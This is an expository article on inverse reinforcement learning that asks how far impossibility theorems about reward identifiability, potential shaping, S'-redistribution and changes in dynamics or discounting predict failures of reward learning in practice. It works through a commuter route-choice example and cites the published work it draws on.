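# How far impossibility theorems about inverse reinforcement learning predict failures of reward learning in practice

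## What does it mean to learn a reward from behaviour, and when has it failed?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and the agent tries to maximise the total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well under it. This works for chess, where winning is easy to define, but works badly for driving, where a good driver weighs speed against comfort, caution and courtesy in proportions she could not write down. With IRL, an engineer can try to infer those proportions from how she drives.

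Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem of learning a reward from behaviour in 2000. Economists had already been working on a closely related problem under another name. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) groups engineers who record helicopter pilots with labour economists who study how workers choose between job offers and health economists who study how physicians choose treatments. All of them have a log of decisions and want to infer the preferences behind it.

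Ng and Russell noted in that first paper that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Theorists have since proved more serious limitations, including that a slight error in the observer's assumptions can lead to a badly wrong reward. Over the same years, engineers successfully used IRL to plan routes, steer cars and fly helicopters. How to reconcile the proofs with these successes depends a good deal on what the reward is for and what counts as getting it wrong.

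### A commuter and two roads

Suppose a commuter leaves home each morning and takes either the motorway or a back road. The situations she can be in, called states, are home, a clear motorway, a jammed motorway, the back road and work. At home she has two actions, one for each road, and she makes no choices after that. The dynamics are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action. In this example, the motorway is clear on 80% of mornings and jammed on the other 20%, while the back road never varies.

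Suppose she cares only about how many minutes the trip takes. Her reward function then has a penalty of 20 for a clear motorway, 60 for a jam and 30 for the back road, plus 1 for the walk from the car park at the motorway end. The walk comes one step after the drive, and each step of delay multiplies a reward or penalty by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the penalty for the walk is 0.9. The average penalty for the motorway is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.9 = 28.9, and the penalty for the back road is 30.

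A policy, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Here it comes down to how often she takes the motorway. The value of a policy is the discounted total that it earns on average, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Always taking the motorway has a value of −28.9 and always taking the back road −30, so the motorway is her best policy by 1.1 minutes. An IRL algorithm works backwards from the policy, or a sample of mornings, usually with some knowledge of the dynamics and the discount factor. It searches for a reward function that would account for what she does.

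### From reward to behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how reward turns into behaviour, called the behavioural model. Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models, according to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

The simplest is optimality: the agent only ever takes actions that are best under its reward function. People are not like that, and a single morning on the back road would refute the model for our commuter if minutes were really all she cared about. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes by making better actions exponentially more likely:

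P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b available in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. With β = 0.5, the motorway's advantage of 1.1 minutes leads the commuter to take it on about 63% of mornings. With β = 5, she takes it on more than 99%, and as β approaches zero, the share approaches 50%.

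In the remaining model, maximum causal entropy, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. The bonus at each step is a weight α times the entropy of the agent's choice, which measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over the actions. The resulting choice rule has the same exponential form, with 1/α in place of β, but its Q also accounts for randomness in later choices. The two models coincide for a commuter with one decision to make, but differ when one choice leads to others. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. Someone who knows that she sometimes misses trains may sensibly take the direct one, while a traveller who never made mistakes would take the faster route. The entropy bonus roughly captures that kind of caution.

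Economists read the same formula differently. They suppose that the commuter never errs, but that each morning something hidden from the observer, such as a low tank or a late start, changes the value of each road. Kang proves that if these changes follow a particular random pattern (a Gumbel distribution) and the scales match, this model and maximum causal entropy yield exactly the same choice probabilities, so no record of her choices, however long, could distinguish them. When she takes the back road, she may be choosing partly at random, or it may be the best choice that day for reasons nobody recorded. The difference doesn't matter for predicting her route, but it probably matters for learning what she values.

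### What the reward is for

Imitation is the least demanding use of a learned reward. The aim is a machine that does what the demonstrator did, in the same environment. Skalse and Abate point out that for this purpose the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help the machine imitate her.

Transfer is more demanding, because an engineer takes a reward learned in one environment and uses it to choose behaviour in another. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. Behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions without a reward function, might teach the robot to turn right at a certain junction, but would give it little guidance at a junction the expert never reached. With IRL, the robot could instead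 learn that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and apply that anywhere in the city. Transfer is the main practical attraction of learning a reward, but a wrong reward that did no harm in the original environment can cause harm in a new one.

Inferred rewards can also be used to find out what a person values, which is much of the reason the field interests philosophers and economists. For this use, the inferred reward must be at least approximately correct, even if no machine ever acts on it. Skalse and Abate wrote their paper mainly with this use in mind. A result that seriously undermines IRL as a way of discovering preferences may not affect a system that only copies its demonstrator.

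The commuter example shows that a reward can work for imitation and still misrepresent what a person values. Leaving travel time aside, suppose she takes the motorway every morning out of a habit formed while the back road was closed. The back road has since reopened, it is quiet and pretty, and she would prefer it if she stopped to think about it. An observer who assumes she chooses optimally infers a reward function that ranks the motorway above the back road. A car trained on that reward imitates her perfectly by taking the motorway every morning, but the reward reverses her actual preference between the roads. Watching her for another year would not help, since she would keep taking the motorway, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from their rationality.

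A learned reward can therefore be called a failure because an agent trained on it behaves differently from the demonstrator, because the agent behaves badly in a new setting, or because the reward describes somebody's values incorrectly. The third failure can occur even when the agent does well on everything an engineer would measure.

### How wrong is a wrong reward?

The usual measure of the damage is regret, the value lost, under the true reward, by following a given policy instead of the best one. With the maximum taken over all policies π′:

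Regret(π) = max J(π′) − J(π)

If the commuter cares about minutes, a car that always takes the back road has a regret of 1.1, and a car that always takes the motorway has none.

Regret grades policies, though, so using it to grade a reward function requires first training a policy on that function. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that this takes a lot of computation, and that when the policy turns out badly it is hard to tell whether the reward or the training was at fault. They also argue that checking the learned reward against held-out data only establishes that it is accurate on similar data, and a policy trained to maximise it will soon reach different situations. Comparing the values of two reward functions directly is worse. If the commuter counts seconds instead of minutes, every value is multiplied by sixty and no choice changes, while two reward functions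 with nearly identical values can favour opposite roads.

Their own proposal is a family of measures called STARC distances (for Standardised Reward Comparison). The calculation first removes two kinds of difference that don't affect how a reward function ranks policies, known as potential shaping and S'-redistribution. One way to do this is to replace each action's reward with how much better that action is than the average under some fixed policy. If the fixed policy is a coin toss, the commuter's average is −29.45, so the motorway gets +0.55 and the back road −0.55. These numbers are then normalised by dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares, here about 0.78. The results are +0.71 and −0.71, and they would be the same whether the reward was in minutes or seconds. In the version that Skalse and Abate adopt as their standard, the distance is half the straight-line distance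 between the two normalised reward functions, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

Each normalised reward function can be pictured as an arrow of length one, so the distance between two of them depends only on the angle between the arrows. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and the two functions rank all policies identically, and 1 when the arrows point in opposite directions and the rankings are reversed. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Skalse and Abate describe this as "nearly orthogonal", which is a little loose, since a right angle gives a distance of 0.71. The distance is also 0.5 when exactly one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value, because that function stays at zero when normalised.

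With only two roads and one decision, the distance can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Adding a ring road makes other values between 0 and 1 possible. Suppose the motorway takes 28 minutes, the back road 30 and the ring road 32, and the learned reward swaps the last two. The distance is then exactly 0.5. Yet both reward functions rank the motorway first, so a car that maximises the learned one has no regret.

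That sounds like a defect in the measure until one looks at what it guarantees. Let R₁ be the true reward function, R₂ the learned one and d the distance between them, and consider any switch from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that does at least as well under R₂. Skalse and Abate prove that the loss under the true reward obeys

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant that does not depend on the two reward functions. They also prove a matching bound from below: some such switch always costs at least a fixed multiple of the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC, an earlier distance that leaves the dynamics out of the calculation, gives neither guarantee in this sense, as Skalse and colleagues show. The price is that a STARC distance holds only for the dynamics and discount factor used to compute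 it.

The guarantee covers every switch between policies, including those that start or end far from the best policy. In the three-road case, a driver might choose between the motorway and the back road by tossing a coin, then switch to taking the ring road every day. Under the learned reward she loses nothing, because both habits average 30 minutes, but her true average rises from 29 minutes to 32, a loss of three minutes when the largest possible loss is four. So a large distance means that some switch would lose a lot under the true reward, but not that training will lead to it.

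The bracketed term in the inequality is the range of the true reward, the gap between the best and worst policies, and the distance measures error as a share of that range. Suppose the motorway beats the back road by one second and the learned reward ranks them the other way round. The commuter loses only a second a day, but the distance is 1, the worst possible, because normalising removes the size of the stakes. If the same reward function also covered running red lights, the one-second mistake would barely affect the distance, because the larger stakes would account for most of the arrow's length. So even if a theorem guarantees a distance close to 1, the loss could be disastrous or negligible, depending on the range of the true reward.

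### When a theorem predicts a failure

Many negative results about IRL show that, under certain conditions, there is at least one true reward function for which the learned one is badly wrong. Such a proof is not enough on its own to predict how a working system will behave.

First, the theorem's conditions have to hold in the system. Skalse and Abate model a learner that has unlimited data and may settle on any reward function that fits it. A route planner whose reward can depend only on distance, speed limits and tolls cannot express most of the reward functions the proof covers, so the theorem does not apply to it without further argument.

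For a theorem to predict failures in practice, its bad cases must also arise there. Skalse and Abate's definitions are worst-case ones, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough for a behavioural model to fail the test. A proof that such a pair exists doesn't show how often it arises. They sketch a probabilistic version, which would ask how likely the learned reward is to be close to the true one, given which rewards people tend to have and which ones the algorithm tends to pick, but they leave most of that work for later. They suspect that at least one of the bad cases is rare. One of their theorems shows that small disturbances in the observed policy can produce the largest possible error in the learned reward, but they note that the proof only finds this problem for reward functions very close to zero everywhere. They expect few agents to have such rewards and few algorithms to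 propose them.

Finally, the failure has to come about in the way the proof describes. Suppose a car trained on the commuter's inferred reward drives straight into roadworks on the motorway. If the inferred reward credited her with a love of motorways when she only wanted to save time, the crash is evidence for the theorems about ambiguity. But it is no evidence for them if the training stopped too early, the demonstrations were too few, or the sensors missed the cones. One check is to train the same car on the true reward and see whether it still drives into the roadworks. Researchers can do that in simulation, where they wrote the true reward themselves, but with a human commuter they have no true reward to train on.

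## What does behaviour leave undetermined about the reward?

Suppose the commuter takes the motorway every morning for a year, and an observer assumes that she chooses optimally. A reward function that assigns zero to everything fits her record perfectly. Under it, every policy has the same value, so every policy is optimal, including hers.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the condition for every alternative action a is

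(P* − Pₐ) V ≥ 0, where V = (I − γP*)⁻¹ R

Here R lists the reward of each state, P* holds the transition probabilities when the agent acts as observed, and Pₐ holds those for action a. V lists the value of each state if the agent keeps acting as observed. The condition means that the agent could not do better in any state by switching to a for one step. If R is zero, V is also zero, and the condition holds because 0 ≥ 0. Any other constant reward also satisfies the condition.

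Constant rewards are the most obvious of the uninformative rewards that fit any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer could also assign a positive reward to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else. The commuter then takes the motorway because she finds taking it rewarding, which is consistent with her behaviour but doesn't explain it. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the reward functions that fit, one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. That rules out the zero reward, but nothing in the agent's behaviour justifies the researchers' preference for a wide margin.

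### Moving reward through time

Some reward functions are harder to tell apart, because they produce identical behaviour even in an agent who makes mistakes. One way to construct them is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the back road has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of zero, with γ = 0.9, then entering the back road adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward. Leaving it subtracts 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9, so the two cancel. The penalty for the drive falls from 30 to 21, but a penalty of 10 follows on arrival, so the total discounted penalty is still 21 + 0.9 × 10 = 30.

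Judged by the individual steps of the new reward function, the commuter seems to prefer driving on the back road (−21) to driving on the motorway (−28 on average). She also seems to dread arriving at work by the back road. Her choices are the same as before, because they depend on total reward.

The same cancellation happens along any path. The extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

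Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so it cancels. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no policy can change where the agent starts. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy. Conversely, they proved that any other change, except multiplying the reward by a positive number, may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. They were studying how engineers add rewards as hints to speed up learning, and they traced some well-known bugs in that practice to hints that did not come from a potential. If an engineer gave the commuter's car the bonus of 9 for entering the back road but forgot the charge for leaving,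 the road's total would rise to −21 and the car would stop using the motorway.

### Moving reward between outcomes

The other change, S'-redistribution, shifts reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. The motorway is clear with probability 0.8 and jammed with probability 0.2, so penalties of 20 when it is clear and 60 when it is jammed average 28. Penalties of 35 for a clear road and 0 for a jam also average 28. A commuter with the first set of penalties prefers a clear road and one with the second prefers a jam, yet both take the motorway equally often. Only their reactions to a jam could tell them apart, and the model doesn't include those.

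Skalse and Abate define S'-redistribution as any change to the reward that preserves the expected reward of every action in every state under the given dynamics. Such a change can alter the rewards for outcomes that never happen without limit. If the motorway has no chance of flooding, the commuter's behaviour is compatible with any feelings about floods. Cao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action, which averages over the outcomes before the analysis starts. An engineer who plans to use the reward after the odds of a jam have changed needs the reward for each outcome, because the average depends on the old odds.

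### What the theorems prove

Skalse and Abate prove that, for Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy agents, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. So a learner with unlimited data and the right behavioural model learns a reward function that has a STARC distance of zero from the true one and ranks every policy correctly in the environment where it watched the agent.

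This conclusion is much milder than IRL's reputation for ambiguity suggests. The inferred reward may badly misdescribe what the commuter feels at each step, but an engineer could still use it to choose among all possible policies for her commute, including ones she has never tried. But the result requires the observer to know the dynamics and the discount factor, and to have the right model of how she makes mistakes.

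The result for optimal agents is weaker, because optimal behaviour determines only which policies are best. In the earlier example, the motorway takes 28 minutes, the back road 30 and the ring road 32. A commuter who always takes the motorway would still do so if the back road took 300 minutes, so an observer can't learn how the two slower roads compare. Skalse and Abate prove that part of the ranking of policies is left undetermined in this way in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. They do not calculate how far apart the compatible reward functions can be, but they expect the distance to be large usually.

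Even to learn which policies are best, an observer needs a demonstrator who takes every optimal action at least some of the time. A commuter who finds the motorway and the back road equally good, for example, has to use both. Under this assumption, a commuter who only ever takes the motorway cannot have a zero reward, because someone who cared about nothing would use both roads. But if she might settle ties by habit, the zero reward fits her behaviour again. Skalse and Abate prove that without the assumption, behaviour does not always determine even which policies are best. Whether an observer can rule out the zero reward depends on how people choose between options they like equally, which he can hardly learn from their recorded behaviour.

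### Why mistakes help

An observer can learn more from a flawed demonstrator than from a perfect one. Suppose the three-road commuter is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5. She takes the motorway on 66.5% of mornings, the back road on 24.5% and the ring road on 9%. To compare any two roads, the observer takes the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies and divides by β. For the back road and the ring road, this gives ln(24.5 / 9) / 0.5, or 2 minutes, which is the true difference. A perfect commuter would take the motorway every morning whether the ring road took 32 minutes or 320, so her choices would not reveal how the other two roads compare.

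A count of unknowns shows what remains. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on the state and the action consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each state must sum to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n, one for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that for a maximum causal entropy agent, the compatible reward functions are exactly those of the form

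R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where α is the weight on entropy and v can be any function of the state. For each choice of v there is one reward function that produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the value of being in state s. The terms in v are potential shaping again, with Φ = −v. Econometricians got there earlier. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that records of choices determine people's utilities only after the analyst has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden influences and the utility of one reference option.

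But mistakes carry information about the reward only if worse mistakes are rarer. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis from entropy to a wide family of smooth terms that lead an agent to spread its choices. The extension does not cover an agent that usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. If the commuter rolls a die one morning in ten to choose her road, she takes the back road and the ring road equally often on those mornings, and the observer cannot tell which is slower.

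A demonstrator's choices also become less informative as the demonstrator gets better. At β = 5, the commuter takes the back road about 22,000 times less often than the motorway, or roughly once in sixty years of daily commuting. The theorem still applies, since it allows for unlimited data, but a real observer would see a commuter who always takes the motorway. Engineers tend to look for the most skilled demonstrators, whose choices reveal least about how much worse the alternatives are.

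### Copying without knowing the reward

Setting v to zero everywhere in the formula above gives a reward of α log π(a | s), which depends only on how often the agent takes each action. For the original commuter, who takes the motorway on 63.4% of mornings with α = 2, this assigns −0.91 to the motorway and −2.01 to the back road. The difference is still 1.1 minutes, so the reward produces the right choices, but it no longer includes the jams or the walk from the car park. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a standard form of IRL, when it searches over rewards of this kind, is equivalent to behaviour cloning, which fits the action frequencies directly. If IRL is to do more than copy behaviour, much of what it adds has to come from limits that an engineer places on the reward in advance.

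In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) limit the possible rewards by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

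Let μ(π) be the list of discounted feature totals that policy π accumulates on average. The value of a policy is then J(π) = w · μ(π), because the weights can come outside the sum. Suppose the learner finds a policy π whose feature totals are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's totals, μ_E. Then

|J(π) − J(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, and the second because w has length at most 1. The argument doesn't depend on which weights are the true ones, so a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature totals does about as well as she does under every reward in the class.

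In a small example without discounting, the two features are sitting in a jam and driving on the back road. A commuter who takes the motorway on 63% of mornings has totals of 0.126 for jams and 0.37 for the back road. A car that takes it on 60% of mornings has totals of 0.12 and 0.40, so the two pairs of totals are about 0.031 apart. Whether she hates jams or loves the back road, the car's value is within 0.031 of hers.

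The inequality doesn't assume a behavioural model either. Abbeel and Ng suppose that the expert is trying to maximise the reward but don't require her to succeed. The drawback is that they compare the learner with the expert rather than with the best possible policy, so if the commuter chooses badly, her car will too.

In each round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm guesses at the reward by finding the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy for those weights. When the margin falls to ε, it mixes the policies so that their combined feature totals are close to the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the weights need not be the true ones. The guarantee applies to the mixture of policies, so an engineer who kept only the last set of weights would not have it.

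They also work out how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, an allowed loss of ε and a failure probability of δ, it suffices to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

With three features, γ = 0.9 and a 5% chance of failure, about 2,900 demonstrations are enough to keep the extra loss below 1, when the largest possible total is 10. The bound depends on the number of features, not the number of states, so it stays the same in a larger environment with the same number of features.

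All this requires the true reward to lie in the assumed class. Suppose the commuter also dreads a level crossing that none of the features record. A car could match her feature totals and still use that crossing every day. Abbeel and Ng prove that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest reward that the features miss in any state. At γ = 0.9, summing the worst case over all future steps gives an extra loss of at most twenty times that reward. The loss is therefore tolerable if the features omit only a mild dislike, but not if they omit something as important as pedestrians.

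Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since proved stronger statistical guarantees for rewards of this linear form when the agent has an entropy bonus. They bound the excess error, which is how much further the learner's trajectories diverge from the expert's than they would under the best reward in the class. In earlier guarantees, this error shrank with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it took four times as many. In their analysis, it takes only twice as many, even if no reward in the class reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. They also bound the error in the weights, but they count an error in each direction only to the extent that it changes the fit to behaviour, so weights that behaviour cannot reveal may still be wrong.

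### When the learner cannot copy the expert

A learner may be unable to match the demonstrator's feature totals. Suppose the commuter listens to the traffic report before she leaves, and takes the back road only when the motorway is jammed. Her average penalty falls to 0.8 × 20.9 + 0.2 × 30, or about 22.7. A car without a radio cannot choose its route this way. If she cares about minutes, the best it can do is take the motorway every morning, for an average penalty of 28.9. That is 6.2 minutes worse than her average, and studying more mornings would not reduce the difference.

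But if she minds sitting in a jam most of all, the car should take the back road every morning. Her record would be the same under either reward function. It didn't matter which one was true while the car could copy her, but now that the car has to do worse than she would on some mornings, the right choice of road depends on it.

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners in this position. Misspecification here means that the learner cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour, not that the observer has made wrong assumptions about her. For example, a self-driving car may not be able to recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction, and a humanoid robot doesn't move like a person. The paper separates the error this causes from errors due to limited demonstrations and imperfect training, which more data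 and computing can reduce.

For one algorithm, they prove that the loss is at most

3 / (1 − γ) × (distance from the expert to the closest available policy) + (sampling error)

The distance compares how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. More demonstrations shrink the sampling error but do not change the first term. The algorithm requires known dynamics and chooses from a finite list of policies, so the theorem mainly shows that a limited number of demonstrations can be enough in principle.

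Espinosa-Dice and colleagues choose among imperfect policies without knowing the reward. They take a class of candidate rewards and look for the policy whose worst shortfall against the expert, under any of those rewards, is smallest. The car without a radio would compromise between saving time and avoiding jams, because it cannot tell which the commuter cares about. This is a sensible response to ambiguity, though it protects the commuter only if her real reward is among the candidates.

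Training such a policy usually takes a lot of trial and error, and earlier methods reduced this by starting the learner's practice from states in the expert's demonstrations. That can backfire when the learner is less capable than the expert. A robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get there, or bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch to insert it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it helps to add starting states that the best policy within the learner's abilities would visit. In simulated locomotion and control tasks, they got better results by drawing those states from other data, such as recordings of less skilled behaviour.

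## When does that ambiguity cause harm in a new environment?

Penalties of 20 for a clear motorway and 60 for a jam fit the commuter's record as well as penalties of 35 and 0. Suppose the first pair is true but an observer infers the second, and then roadworks raise the chance of a jam from 20% to 50%. Including the walk from the car park, the motorway's true average penalty rises to 40.9, so the commuter would do better on the back road, where the penalty is still 30. Under the learned reward, the motorway's average penalty falls to 18.4. A car that maximises the learned reward therefore stays on the motorway and loses her 10.9 minutes a morning on average.

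Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of failure is possible after any change in the dynamics, however small, even if it affects only one state. Whatever the true reward is, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour include pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is at, or arbitrarily close to, its maximum. The theorem covers every behavioural model whose predictions stay the same under S'-redistribution, including optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

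The distance in the theorem is between two candidates, not between a candidate and the true reward. But if two arrows point in opposite directions, any third arrow is at least 90 degrees from one of them. So some candidate is at a distance of at least about 0.71 from the true reward, unless the true reward gives every policy the same value.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the theorem with an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to move it one square right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes, while another gives −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so both make going right attractive. On a grid that isn't slippery, a step to the right always goes straight, so the second reward function gives it −1. If leftward steps have the opposite values, the two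 reward functions lead the agent in opposite directions on this grid.

As long as the discount factor stays the same, only S'-redistribution causes harm. Potential shaping is harmless because its terms cancel along every path, however likely the new environment makes that path.

### How extreme must a bad reward be?

The theorem allows rewards of any size, and for a slight change in the dynamics it needs large ones. Consider an action with two equally likely outcomes, one paying +K and the other −K. Its average is zero for every K, so the demonstrator's behaviour reveals nothing about K. If the probability of the first outcome rises to 0.51, the action is worth

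0.51K − 0.49K = 0.02K

Suppose the alternative is a sure reward of 1 and the true K is zero. The learned reward leads the agent to take the gamble only if 0.02K is greater than 1, so the learned K must exceed 50. If the probability had changed by a tenth as much, the learned K would have to exceed 500.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let D be the difference between the learned and true rewards for each outcome of an action, and let p and q be the old and new probabilities of the outcomes. D averages zero under p, because otherwise the learned reward would not fit. Under q its average is

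Σ q D = Σ (q − p) D ≤ max |D| × Σ |q − p|

In a single decision, the regret is at most twice the right-hand side, since the learned reward may overrate one action and underrate another. An engineer who knows that every outcome is worth between -10 and 10 can therefore dismiss the gamble, which would appear to be worth at most 0.2. An algorithm that penalizes large rewards would also be unlikely to return K = 50 when K = 0 fits just as well.

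This protection is weaker when the same error recurs. If the gamble is available at every step and the sure reward only once, then at γ = 0.99 the gamble's apparent value adds up to 100 × 0.02K, or 2K, so any K above 0.5 misleads the agent.

The true reward must also satisfy the bound. A driver may consider a crash ten thousand times worse than a minute's delay. If ice raises the chance of a crash by one in a thousand, avoiding it is worth a ten-minute delay to her. If an engineer capped all penalties at the equivalent of a 50-minute delay, the cap would exclude her real preferences, and the learned reward would badly underrate the danger of ice. So a bound is most useful where the stakes are known to be modest, as in choosing between equally safe delivery routes.

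### Changing the discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for discounting. If the demonstrator uses one discount factor and an engineer plans with another, the candidates include pairs at the maximum distance, however close the two factors are. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect what happens next, because the discount factor then doesn't change which policy is best.

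This time potential shaping causes the trouble. Let γ₁ be the demonstrator's discount factor and γ₂ the engineer's. The shaping terms cancel at γ₁, but at γ₂ they add up to

Σ γ₂ᵗ [γ₁Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) Σ γ₂ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second changes the ranking of policies by adding, at every step, a bonus proportional to the potential of the state the agent enters.

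Suppose a delivery robot is at its depot, which has a potential of K. The true reward is 0 for each step it stays and 1 for leaving to deliver a parcel, which ends the task, so the robot should leave. The shaped reward is 0.99K − K, or −0.01K, for each step it stays and 1 − K for leaving. At the demonstrator's discount factor of 0.99, staying forever has a total value of −0.01K × 100 = −K, so leaving is still better by 1.

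At a planning factor of 0.95, the penalties for staying add up to −0.01K × 20 = −0.2K, while leaving is still worth 1 − K. Staying has gained 0.8K relative to leaving, so the robot never delivers the parcel if K is above 1.25. None of the single-step rewards needs to be much larger than the reward for the parcel, so a cap on rewards that excluded the gamble with K = 50 would not exclude this case.

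Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.95 shortens an agent's planning horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, from 100 to 20. In the depot example, the error is K times one minus the ratio of the new horizon to the old, or K(1 − 20/100) = 0.8K. If the planning factor were 0.989 instead, K would have to exceed 11 to keep the robot at the depot. The error is larger when the agent plans further ahead than the demonstrator does. With a true factor of 0.95 and a planning factor of 0.99, the error is 4K in the other direction, and a potential of −0.25 is enough to keep the robot at the depot.

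The size of the error also depends on how long the agent stays in the shaped state. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent either goes straight to its destination or passes through an intermediate state once. One visit changes the value by only (γ₁ − γ₂)K, or 0.04K with these numbers, so the potential must exceed 25 to reverse a preference worth 1. Tasks that involve waiting, parking or holding a position are therefore more exposed to this error than tasks that keep the agent moving.

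Engineers often choose a discount factor to make planning easier, and they rarely know the demonstrator's. A mismatch of this size is therefore quite plausible, more so than a reward of 50 on a coin toss.

Restricting the form of the reward can help even where limiting its size does not. Skalse and Abate note that if a reward function may give reward for only one transition, such as delivering the parcel, no two candidates differ by potential shaping. If the reward may depend only on the state and the action, no two differ by S'-redistribution. Either restriction helps only if the true reward has the assumed form and the algorithm returns only rewards of that form.

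Restricting the reward to states and actions also leaves some harmful ambiguity, because shaping and redistribution can still be combined. Suppose the learned reward adds a penalty of 10 for being in a jam and offsets it with a bonus for setting out on the motorway. With γ = 0.9 and a 20% chance of a jam, a bonus of 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 cancels the expected penalty. If the chance of a jam rises to 50%, the expected penalty becomes 4.5 but the bonus is still 1.8, so the learned reward undervalues the motorway by 2.7 minutes.

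### Watching the same person in different conditions

An observer can also learn more by watching the commuter after conditions change. Let c and j be her total penalties for a clear and a jammed morning, including the walk. While the chance of a jam is 20%, the observer can derive one equation from her choices, 0.8c + 0.2j = 28.9, taking the 30 minutes on the back road as his reference. If minor roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 30%, then with β = 0.5 she takes the motorway on 19% of mornings instead of 63%. The observer can infer that the motorway is now 2.9 minutes worse than the back road, so 0.7c + 0.3j = 32.9. Solving the two equations gives c = 20.9 and j = 60.9, which are the true values.

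The two conditions have to differ enough. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.1 × (j − c) = 4. If the observer misjudges the right-hand side by half a minute, his estimate of the difference between a jam and a clear road is off by 5 minutes. If the chance of a jam had risen by only one percentage point, the same mistake would have made his estimate off by 50 minutes.

The idea extends to environments with many states. For a maximum causal entropy agent, behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to a free number v(s) for each state. With n states and k actions, requiring the same reward to explain behaviour in two environments gives n × k equations for 2n unknowns. If the two environments differ enough, the equations leave only a constant undetermined, and adding a constant to every reward is harmless when all policies run for the same length of time. Cao and colleagues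 (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) proved results of this kind for an observer who knows the expert's policy in each environment.

In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh looked for ways to resolve the ambiguity by collecting more evidence. A year later, they and Nan Jiang showed that a learner can identify the reward if it chooses the tasks and sees the expert's full policy in each one, as Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) describe in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

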